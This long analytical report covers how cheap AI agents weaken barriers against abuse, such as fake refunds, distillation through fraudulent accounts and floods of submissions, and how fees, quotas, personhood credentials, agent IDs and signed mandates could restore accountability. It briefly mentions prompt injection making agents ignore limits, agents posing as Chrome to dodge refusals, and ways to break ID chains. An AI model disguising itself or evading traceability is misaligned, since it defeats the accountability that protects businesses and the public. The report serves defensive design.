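Even a model that can solve a CAPTCHA may not be the cheapest way past it. In the tests for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, an agent running on GPT-5.2 cost $6.02 per puzzle and solved 5.9% of them, or about $100 per solved puzzle. Large abusers could already hire people to solve CAPTCHAs for far less, so agents change little for them. Agents could matter to small abusers, who never had enough business to make hiring solvers worth the trouble.

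### Limits on accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of evading its limits by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies were allegedly doing this for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's terms forbid this kind of use, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

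Spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges come to fewer than 700 per account. A cap low enough to stop this traffic would also stop many ordinary customers. Companies that resell access ran the accounts in large networks. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. In the refund example, where one account can take $120 before staff close it, 24,000 accounts could take about $2.9 million.

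Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it is accusing its competitors and uses the episode to argue for export controls. It also does not claim that AI agents opened the accounts, so the case is better evidence of the weakness Douceur described than of any effect agents have on it. Agents would make the problem worse because each account could have its own agent to run it.

The resemblance between accounts exposed the campaigns. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow abilities. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and kept the same timing. Anthropic says it traced these accounts to particular researchers and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The limit on each account failed to contain the misuse, but Anthropic had enough evidence to identify who was behind it.

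### Forged documents

Identity checks usually depend on a document, as do many applications that ask for other proof. Schmitz and colleagues include one case of forgery, in which some people in Brazil tried to get a temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. The government responded by improving its tools for detecting fakes. The refund shop's request for a photograph of damaged goods has the same weakness, because it deters liars only while a convincing fake takes effort to make.

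The Brazilian case shows that a check is vulnerable when a clerk judges a document by its appearance, because the clerk has to keep up with whatever software can draw. Looking up the document's number in the issuer's own records avoids this problem, since a certificate that no doctor issued will have no matching record, however convincing it looks. South Korea applied this kind of check to AI-written court papers when it introduced a service for verifying case numbers. Because the Brazilian case involved a medical certificate, it does not measure how often forged identity papers or artificial faces get past a bank.

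Fraudsters also look for places with light checks. Anthropic found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification in all three.

### Which barriers still work

The barriers had done different jobs, so losing one is not the same as losing another.

| Barrier | What it mainly did | Condition in late 2026 |
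|---|---|---|
| Effort of writing | Added cost; screened out people who wanted little | Fell |
| CAPTCHAs | Added cost | Weakened |
| Caps per account | Gave defenders time | Weakened |
| Documents judged by appearance | Added cost; exposed the person | Weakened |
| Attendance in person | Added cost; exposed the person | Held |
| Payment | Added cost; screened out people who wanted little | Held |
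| Caps per verified person | Gave defenders time | Held |

The barriers that held all require something an operator can't copy, such as a physical body, money or a place in an official register. Attendance in person is the clearest case, though this is inferred from what software cannot do and has not been tested in a trial. An operator can still pay people to attend, but has to pay what people charge and risk one of them talking. A payment costs an agent's operator as much as anyone else, and it can also reveal who paid, as it did when Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts. It deters only if the amount is large enough, and $405 was too little. A cap per person, such as one tax return a year, limits the total that can be submitted however many agents are used, provided that the identity check behind it works.

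CAPTCHAs and per-account limits still stop careless or poorly funded abuse. How well they work could change quickly, because it depends on how the next models perform and how much fraudulent accounts cost. The effort of writing is unlikely to become a barrier again, at least for services that accept free text online.

### More claims do not always mean more misuse

Much of the activity that followed the fall of these barriers was legitimate, including most of the surges in demand for public services. Anyone may file a federal lawsuit without a lawyer. Georgetown Law's sharpest criticism of Shah and Levy is that they call these litigants a burden on the courts, when the litigants have merely found a tool they can afford. In the cases of the Brazilian certificates and the fraudulent Claude accounts, however, people lied to get something they had no right to.

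The shop can't distinguish genuine claims from an attack by counting requests. Suppose 2,000 of its customers each have a genuine complaint worth $8. None of them files a claim when it takes $10 of effort, but all of them do when an agent can file it for five cents, and the shop pays out $16,000. The surge in weekly claims would look like an attack, even though the shop owed the money all along. To tell the difference, the shop has to check a sample of the claims to see how many are false.

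Some conduct falls between honest use and fraud. Courts have long dealt with vexatious litigants, who bring one hopeless case after another, each of which they are entitled to file. Judges could handle them individually because the work of bringing cases kept their numbers small, but Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to make such litigants much more common.

Legitimate requests can also cause trouble for an institution that depends on some people not making them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If agents helped everyone entitled to a benefit apply for it, the department would run short of money.

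## Fees, quotas and proof of being a person

When agents can act many times with little effort or money, the most direct response is to restore a limit. A website can demand computing work or money for each act, or limit how many acts each human being may take. These ideas predate AI agents, and researchers worked out much of the arithmetic for e-mail more than twenty years ago.

### Paying in computing time

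Dwork and Naor, two researchers at IBM, proposed a kind of computational postage in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993) after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. The sender's computer has to solve a moderately hard problem before the recipient accepts a message. One candidate problem was finding a square root modulo a prime number. For example, 6 is a square root of 13 modulo 23, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. If the prime has hundreds of digits, finding the root takes a computer many multiplications, but checking it takes only one.

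The best-known version, hashcash, uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of zeros and ones called a hash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and keeps changing the number until the hash starts with enough zeros. Getting *n* zeros takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts on average, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient can check the result by computing a single hash. A spammer can't reuse a solution for another recipient, because the address is part of the text.

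Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate e-mails a day, excluding mailing lists. A spammer spent about $1 a day on owning and running a computer and another $1 on labour. Advertisers had at times paid 0.1 cents a message, and at that price the spammer would break even at 2,000 messages a day. To keep spammers below that number, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. The resulting limit is 33 times the average legitimate volume, but that margin falls to about 8 because spammers would buy fast computers.

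Many spammers could use other people's computers, which viruses already let them take over, instead of buying their own. A puzzle running in the background is nearly invisible to the owner. If spammers control a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate e-mail means limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle must take 346 seconds. An average honest sender's computer would then spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

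Few people send an average amount of mail, however. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the daily limits would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending all their mail. An hourly limit would have affected up to 13% of legitimate users, because people often switch on a computer just before they write, whereas a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night. Such a scheme is plausible only if honest and hostile users differ by "many orders of magnitude" in the work they can do, but here they differed by factors of 4 and 8.

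Computers have changed since 2004, but the argument depends on the ratio between honest and hostile use, which faster machines alone don't improve. A system could exempt senders with a good reputation from the puzzle, but Laurie and Clayton expected such hybrids to be complex and fragile. The hybrids would also share a weakness of reputation systems, which is that anyone with a bad reputation can take a new name.

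In the refund example, the shop has to add at least $4.95 to the cost of each claim to eliminate the operator's profit. If a 2004 computer costs $1 a day to run, the puzzle would have to occupy it for about five days. An honest customer would have to wait that long for a $20 refund, while an operator using hijacked machines would pay nothing and still make $4.95 a claim.

### Paying in money

A fee is the same however fast the payer's computer is, and the recipient keeps the money, whereas a puzzle only uses electricity. In slides for a talk, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per e-mail would total $91 billion a year. But a much smaller fee would be enough. On their figures, 0.1 cents would match the highest price spammers had charged and cost the owner of an average computer about $22 a year. Collecting such tiny sums was the harder problem, since electronic cash had not caught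 on.

A false refund claim earns far more than a spam message, so the shop needs a larger fee. A $5 fee raises the agent's cost from $15.05 to $20.05 a claim, so the operator loses five cents on each $20 refund. The fee also takes a quarter of an honest customer's refund.

In general, the fee has to exceed *g* − *e* − *pf*, the gain minus the effort and the expected penalty. With the same 5% chance of detection and the same $300 penalty, larger claims need much larger fees:

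| Refund claimed | Fee that removes the profit from a false claim | Share of an honest refund |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4.95 | 25% |
| $40 | $24.95 | 62% |
| $100 | $84.95 | 85% |

A flat $5 fee would therefore push the operator towards false claims for more expensive goods. A shop would presumably check those claims more closely, and better checking usually costs honest customers less than a fee does. Each extra percentage point of detection adds $3 to the expected penalty, so the fee can be $3 lower. If the shop caught 6% of false $20 claims instead of 5%, a fee of just over $1.95 would be enough.

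People who are owed money by the shop would also have to pay the fee. The 2,000 customers with genuine $8 complaints would still file them, since each would gain $2.95, but the shop would take back $10,000 of the $16,000 it owed them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, object that payments are hardest on people with low incomes and still fail to stop the most profitable abuse. The shop could waive the fee for poor customers, as American courts do, but it would then have to check what they can afford. Or it could return the fee on genuine claims, which would make the fee a deposit.

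### One allowance per person

A quota can leave the first few claims free for everyone and refuse the rest. To apply it per person, the shop has to know that two accounts belong to two different people, or a Sybil attack will defeat it. Adler and colleagues argue that e-mail addresses, phone numbers and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show this. The lack of such a check can harm public bodies too. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator's consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally.

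The shop could ask every customer for a passport, but it would collect far more information than it needs, and software can now fake a photograph of someone holding one. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential instead. A credential is a digital statement, signed by its issuer, that the holder has some property. In this case the property is being a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer. It works in four steps:

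1. **Issue.** A person gives the issuer, perhaps a government office, some evidence that software can't produce by itself, such as a passport that once required a visit in person. The issuer checks that this person has no credential yet and puts one on their phone.
2. **Proof.** When the customer opens an account, the shop asks for proof of personhood. The phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The shop learns that the customer holds a valid credential, but not which one.
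3. **Counting.** The phone also gives the shop a pseudonym that works only there. One common way to create it is to feed a secret from the credential and the shop's name into a one-way function, which always returns the same result for the same shop. If the customer tries to open a second account, the shop sees the pseudonym again and can refuse.
4. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or the holder has to prove from time to time that they still have the original document. This limits the use of stolen or borrowed credentials.

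The issuer doesn't find out where people use their credentials, and two shops can't tell that they share a customer, even if they and the issuer pool their records. If a shop bans a pseudonym, the person behind it can't come back under a new one. But the shop has no name to give a court, so it can stop a cheat but can't recover its money without a link to a responsible party.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single issuer controls who may take part online. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so a person can hold a few but not thousands. As with a capped account, one credential allows six false claims, worth $120, before staff react. If the shop accepts credentials from four issuers, one person can take up to $480. An operator would need 1,667 credentials to file 10,000 false claims before staff react.

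### Proof of personhood in 2026

World ID, the best-known commercial attempt at such a system, uses an iris scan to establish that someone is human. In July 2026, its foundation raised $52 million (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*), while Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder were integrating the system. By October, its app was available in more than 150 countries (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). The company also outlined possible checks for AI agents that act on a person's behalf. The same month, it launched tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials with agent verification and tests that a live person is in front of the camera (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

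Downloads are a poor guide to how many people a shop could verify this way, because full proof of being human still requires a scan at one of World's devices, called Orbs. Launches and partnerships don't show how much fraud the system prevents. A shop that accepted only World ID would depend on one issuer, which Adler and colleagues advise against. Several of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, but their paper endorses no particular design. They also mention a government example, British Columbia's Person Credential.

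### Rented credentials, multiple agents and missing documents

A person short of money could enrol honestly and then rent out the credential for a stranger's agent to use. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" of such people to appear if one credential can open unlimited accounts, just as people already solve CAPTCHAs for bots. A quota reduces the value of a rented credential, but not necessarily by enough to prevent renting. At the shop, a rented credential could earn the operator up to $119.70 (six claims at $20, less five cents each). The operator would face no expected penalty, because the credential hides their identity, unless the shop can trace the refunds. Many people would rent out a credential for less than $119.70.

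Privacy makes renting more attractive because shops can't tell one another which credential was misused. The operator could use the same one at 50 similar shops and take nearly $6,000. Requiring owners to renew in person doesn't prevent this if they are willing to turn up. The shop's best defence is probably a smaller allowance. If it pays each person only one refund until staff have reviewed the claim, a rented credential is worth at most $19.95 there.

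Someone who runs ten agents for lawful purposes is easier to accommodate if the shop counts people rather than agents, so that all ten share the same two claims a day. Adler and colleagues describe an imaginary company that similarly limits how many video avatars one person can authorise, even across several accounts. But a carer who handles refunds for twenty elderly clients would use up the allowance at once, and a company can't enrol because it isn't a human being. Both need exceptions, which staff have to check.

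An issuer that requires a passport or tax number excludes honest people who don't have one. Other issuers could rely on biometrics or on vouching by acquaintances, though vouching is open to the abuse that Douceur described. Each issuer added for people without documents also lets everyone else get one more credential, which some would rent out. The shop could avoid this by offering customers without a credential a slower refund, paid once their returned goods arrive.

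### The STOC 2027 rules

Academic conferences face a similar problem with paper submissions, which are legitimate in themselves. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and a committee of 99 researchers chooses its papers. For the 2027 meeting, it adopted rules that combine a quota, exposure and effort. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding them. The committee feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI.

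Each person may be an author of at most five submissions. The committee publishes every submission with its authors' names, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the paper. Any paper without a video uploaded by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

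STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 before the videos were due.

The quota was never likely to hold down the total. As few as 333 people, each writing alone, could have submitted all 1,665 papers without breaking it. It does limit how much of the committee's time one person can take up, and at least one author reached the limit, with five consecutive entries on the list. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has a much looser general limit of 25 papers per author. But its *2027 Author Guidelines* add a stricter limit for newcomers. Each person may submit only one paper on which no author has had work accepted at certain conferences. This does more to stop a flood of papers from outside the field, but it also holds back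 talented beginners.

The video tests whether an author understands the paper, which a quota can't do. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that faking a video of an author with AI would be too expensive for now. He worries that the videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers, and that the quota could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. Watching all 1,665 videos, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would also take the committee between 555 and 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per member.

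It is too early to say whether the rules worked. Submissions to STOC 2027 roughly doubled, but they also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Nobody can tell how many papers the rules kept away, because there was no STOC 2027 without them to compare against. The total also doesn't show how many papers were poor or how many authors failed to understand their own work. The number of papers withdrawn for lack of a video would be more informative, since it would include papers whose authors were willing to submit them but not to explain them. It won't be clear whether the talks improve until the conference in June 2027.

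*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes no longer treating written effort as a sign of quality. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. People would read the brief to judge whether the work is worth pursuing, and AI models would check the experimental record in the appendix. People would have much less to read for each submission, but AI can write a brief as easily as a full paper, and 1,665 briefs would still come to about 2.5 million words. A conference that adopted the plan would probably need a quota as well.

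## Linking an agent to whoever is responsible for it

Quotas and personhood credentials can stop a cheat, but they don't identify anyone the shop can sue. To hold someone responsible for a false claim, the shop has to connect the agent that filed it to a person or firm that a court can reach.

In the refund example, a small improvement in tracing is enough to make false claims unprofitable. The shop has to spot a false claim and then trace it to the operator. If it spots 10% of false claims and can trace half of those, the operator has a 5% chance of being caught, the figure used so far. If better identification lets the shop trace 70% of the claims it spots, that chance rises to 7% without any change in its fraud checks. The expected penalty rises from $15 to $21 and the agent's total cost from $15.05 to $21.05, so the operator loses $1.05 on average on each $20 claim.

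The margin is small and depends on collecting the penalty. If one penalty in ten goes unpaid, the expected penalty falls to $18.90 and the operator again profits, by $1.05 a claim.

### Four questions about an agent

"Agent identity" can refer to which software the agent is, who runs it, whom it acts for, or what it is allowed to do. The first three can involve different parties. When an office worker sets up a shopping agent to order supplies, the software comes from a provider, the worker runs it, and it acts for the employer, who is the principal. The agent might be allowed to spend up to $500 at approved shops.

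A counterparty rarely needs all four answers. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. A shop can check that an agent has permission to buy something without learning who gave it. "Which software" can also mean either a product or one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that engineers were still discussing this distinction at the latest San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

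### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues describe three tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that answer different parts of this.

Identity binding means checking who a person or firm is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a register link a car to a driver. The link doesn't have to be public, and it can include several parties, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and an insurer.

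An auditor might certify facts about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or that it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Such a certificate is useful only if the certifier is reliable. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because dubious sites had more reason to want it.

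An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent and includes information about it, such as certificates, past incidents or a bound identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident records. A shop could use the ID to report a malfunctioning instance to its provider, which could then shut it down everywhere. If the shop only revoked the instance's access, the instance could keep operating at other shops.

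An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the shop, forge one in a provider's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent the third attack, the provider has to tie the ID to each of the agent's outputs. An ID protected in all these ways can still contain mistakes, such as a link to outdated documentation. It also leads to a responsible person only if somebody has bound an identity to it.

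### Following one purchase

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy headphones from the shop overnight for no more than $100. Several digital signatures could accompany the purchase. A signer creates a signature with a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a holder of the private key signed the exact text.

The agent begins by opening the shop's website. Most agents that identify themselves do so by sending a name, which any other program can copy. Websites can also check the internet address that a request comes from, but cloud companies own many of these addresses and rent them to all kinds of customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a protocol known as Web Bot Auth, which builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web messages:

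1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs its request and includes that address, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The shop fetches the keys from the address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the keys for later requests.

A valid signature proves that someone with one of the provider's private keys signed the parts of the request it covers. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature covers the name of the shop's website but not the page or the content. Anyone who intercepted such a request could reuse its signature for a different request to the same shop until the signature expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The signer can also cover the page and the content, and a shop should require this before it pays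 refunds.

A provider with a bad reputation can also abandon its web address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. So the shop has the same reason to distrust a new address that Friedman and Resnick's players had to distrust a new name.

The shop now knows which provider's key signed the request, but not who the agent is shopping for. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, handles a simpler kind of delegation, such as letting a calendar service read a traveller's bookings from an airline. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth fits agents badly unless someone adapts it. An agent either reuses the customer's token, so the shop can't tell the two apart, or relies on a permanent key that grants far too much access. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, has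 developed "on-behalf-of" tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version with three linked tokens. The customer logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing her. She registers the agent, which gets its own token. She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The delegation token can also include an address where the shop can check whether she has withdrawn the permission.

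These tokens prove that the holder of a particular account gave this agent these permissions. They don't necessarily show who the account holder is, because the design works with anything from an e-mail account to a robust digital identity.

The permissions also have to be precise enough for software to enforce. South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent can reach, because instructions in ordinary language are open to interpretation and a malicious web page can cause an agent to ignore them. A $100 limit that the payment system enforces still holds after such an attack. An AI model could translate the customer's wishes into strict rules for the customer to approve, but people who see too many approval requests tend to grant them without reading them.

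Payment adds a signed record of what the customer agreed to. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google developed, calls this record a mandate. Because the customer will be asleep when the agent buys the headphones, she approves limits in advance:

1. On a screen that no AI model controls, she signs an open mandate for headphones costing up to $100. It includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
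2. The agent chooses a pair, and the shop signs the contents and price of the basket.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate tied to that exact basket.
4. The shop checks that the basket is within the customer's limits, and the company that supplies her payment details checks the payment in the same way. Both must use ordinary program code for this rather than a language model.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

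If the customer later complains that the agent spent $180, these records show what limit she approved and what the shop offered, but not whether she understood the limit or whether the headphones arrived in working order. A mandate therefore makes it hard to claim a refund for a purchase that never happened, but someone can still buy headphones and falsely report them broken. AP2 also allows a trusted agent provider to sign in place of the customer, in which case the shop has only the provider's word that she agreed.

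Together, the signatures answer the four questions as follows:

| | Which software? | Who runs it? | For whom? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The provider's | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delegation token | The registered agent | Usually the account holder | The account holder | Whatever the token lists |
| Payment mandate | Whatever holds the agent's key | Unknown | Whoever approved the limits | Buy within those limits |

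None of the rows contains a legal name. The shop gets one only if somebody checked the customer's identity when she opened the account.

### Taking permission back

If an attacker hijacks the agent, the customer needs to cancel its permissions quickly. She can withdraw a delegation token immediately, but this protects her only if the shop checks for withdrawals before each sale. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task requires.

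Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. A provider that discovers a theft removes the key from its published list, but each website keeps accepting the key until its saved copy of the list expires. In Meunier and Major's sample list, copies last 24 hours. A thief who filed a false $20 claim every ten seconds could file 8,640 in that time, worth $172,800, if the shop relied on the signature alone.

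### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Most of these standards are unfinished. Web Bot Auth was still a working draft in September 2026, although a blog post, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April as the IETF group's deadline for submitting its specifications for approval. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which a signing agent's operator can state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The shop would still have to decide whether to believe the card. The San Francisco meeting also included a preliminary session on tracing delegation between agents.

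Payments are at a similar stage. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group, announced work on standards for how agents log in and pay. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible scheme for authorising and controlling what an agent does. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* treats both as foundations to evaluate and develop further.

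PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports Google's figure that more than 60 firms supported the launch of AP2, which counts endorsements rather than payments. The software vendor Lumar's July 2026 assessment, *AP2*, describes adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat.

An independent survey also found little documented disclosure. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published a stable name and internet addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The survey relied on public documents, so some agents may disclose more than their makers say, and practice may have improved since.

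Some websites refuse agents that identify themselves without proof. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular websites in October 2026, changing only the name that their program gave. When it called itself ChatGPT-User, the name that ChatGPT uses to fetch pages, 21.2% of the sites refused pages that they served to the same program under the name Chrome, compared with 0.5% when it called itself Firefox. On a smaller sample of sites, at least 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the program claimed to be Chrome, which creates a strong incentive to lie.

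Proof of identity removes much of this penalty. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that sites had withheld from their imitation of Anthropic's page fetcher and requested them through the real one, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages, sites blocked 2%, and the fetcher itself declined 14%. The test covered one company's fetcher and involved reading pages rather than buying anything, but it suggests that many sites object less to AI agents than to programs that can't prove which agent they are.

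### Stolen keys and hired names

A signature made with a stolen key implicates the wrong person. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise or money to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or as the only evidence.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to make a stolen key useless. A key proves only that someone possesses it, so the system also requires the agent's owner to pass a biometric check, using their face or fingerprint. To prevent a thief from secretly substituting another program, the agent then produces a cryptographic proof that it is running the one its owner registered, without revealing the program's sensitive details. So far, Lin and colleagues have built and tested a prototype.

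Biometrics don't help if the person whose identity is used is cooperating. A front man can register an operator's agent in his own name for a fee, just as people can rent out personhood credentials. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, and think some people would refuse for fear of damaging their reputation.

A front man with more to lose will usually charge more. If he has savings and faces a 7% chance of being caught and a $300 penalty, he should want at least $21 per claim, which is more than the claim brings in. A front man with no money or property that could be seized may not care about a penalty he can't pay. If he accepts $5 per claim, the operator makes $14.95. The shop then has the front man's correct legal name but can't collect from him, though he might identify the operator to the police if he knows who they are.

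### Sub-agents and anonymous agents

An agent can divide a task among sub-agents, perhaps at several providers. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to the agent that created it, the police can use the providers' records to trace a single call back to the user. But the user can break the chain by copying the instructions into a new session by hand, choosing providers that don't issue IDs, or running the agents on their own computers.

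The new standards only partly address this. A Web Bot Auth request can include several signatures, and one signer can include another's signature in what it signs, to preserve evidence that the other took part. Meunier and Major state that this does not express delegation or consent. AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents for later. Until standards cover delegation, the shop can refuse to pay when the agent filing a claim can't show an unbroken chain to a verified customer. Some honest customers would then have to file their claims themselves.

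The easiest way to avoid all these checks is to leave the agent unidentified. The shop can't infer much from a missing signature, since most web requests, including those from people, don't have one. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past bot detection and browse "like a human".

The shop would not have to detect agents if it paid refunds only to accounts with a verified owner, whether a person or an agent filed the claim. Anyone could still browse anonymously. Chan and colleagues similarly favour IDs mainly for consequential actions, such as large payments and contacting people, and suggest that services restrict unidentified agents rather than exclude them. The refund rule would leave an anonymous agent little to gain from the shop, but it would also make people who never use agents prove who they are to get a refund.

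### The privacy objection

Identification could expose much more about people than web browsing already does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would reveal only an interest in flying. If several services could link the agent's requests to one another and to its user, they could also infer the user's medical condition, budget and job search.

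Identification would also deter some people from lawful activity. Chan and colleagues mention whistleblowers and people who would be in danger if others could find them. Hackers might steal a provider's list linking agents to users, or a government might demand it. Meunier and Major recommend that signing keys represent a company or a role rather than an individual, which protects users but leaves the shop without the customer's name.

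One reply, suggested by Chan and colleagues in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, is to have a trusted intermediary hold the customer's identity and reveal it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary would check the customer's name once, and each shop would see only a pseudonym, as with a personhood credential. But here a shop could learn the name through a lawful demand, such as a court order.

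The pseudonyms keep shops from learning who their customers are, but hackers or an overreaching government could still get the names from the intermediary, which holds the list linking pseudonyms to customers. Safeguards would have to cover who can request a name and on what evidence, which Chan and colleagues leave open.

Sealing also weakens deterrence against small frauds. No shop will go to court over $20, though it might over 10,000 claims worth $200,000 under one pseudonym. An operator who takes a little from each of many shops, as with a rented personhood credential, gives none of them much reason to act. The intermediary knows which pseudonyms belong to the same person, so it could add up the shops' complaints. This would involve tracking people across services, although the intermediary could track only the pseudonyms that shops have reported.

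### The gatekeeper objection

Whoever decides which identities count can decide which agents may use the web. Chen and colleagues found that two companies that relay and protect web traffic, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49% of the sites in their study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the refusals that AI fetchers met, 88% came from sites whose published instructions for bots did not exclude those fetchers. A site's owner may have chosen the stricter rule, but an outsider can't see who made the decision or appeal it.

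Many of the same firms are writing the standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and according to the FIDO Alliance, members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. These firms have an interest in rules that suit large companies, but their involvement isn't evidence of bad faith, since a payment standard that card networks ignored would be of little use.

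Shops also have a commercial interest in recognising agents. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest item never looks at an advertisement, and a shop that can recognise such agents can turn them away. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against the AI search company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. People don't normally have to announce that they have sent an assistant to a shop, but a human assistant can't visit thousands of shops at once.

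Sealed identity answers part of this objection. A shop that learns only that some verified person or firm is responsible for an agent can't discriminate between customers by name, though it can still discriminate between providers, because a signed request reveals which provider's agent sent it. The intermediaries that hold the names would also become gatekeepers, so customers would need several to choose from.

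Signatures make it cheaper for small operators to identify their agents. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, whereas buying a dedicated block of internet addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the issue of security certificates for websites. These people could then get an ID without going through a large provider, but each website, or the company that filters its traffic, would still choose which IDs to accept.

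## Records of what agents did

Suppose the shop uses identity binding to trace 10,000 false refund claims to a customer. He admits that his agent filed them but denies telling it to lie. He may be telling the truth, since an agent can misread a refund policy. He owes the shop its money either way, but whether he also deserves a penalty depends on what he told the agent to do. The shop needs a record of the agent's work to find that out.

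### What a record has to contain

| Part of the record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Get refunds for anything that arrived broken" | Did the customer ask for false claims? |
| Permission | May file claims of up to $50 on his account | Did the agent exceed what he allowed? |
| Each action, with its time and result | 02:14, claimed $20 for order 311 as broken; shop paid | What did the agent do, and what did it gain? |
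| Each handover | Gave a second agent 500 orders and told it to report them all as broken | Where did the lie begin? |

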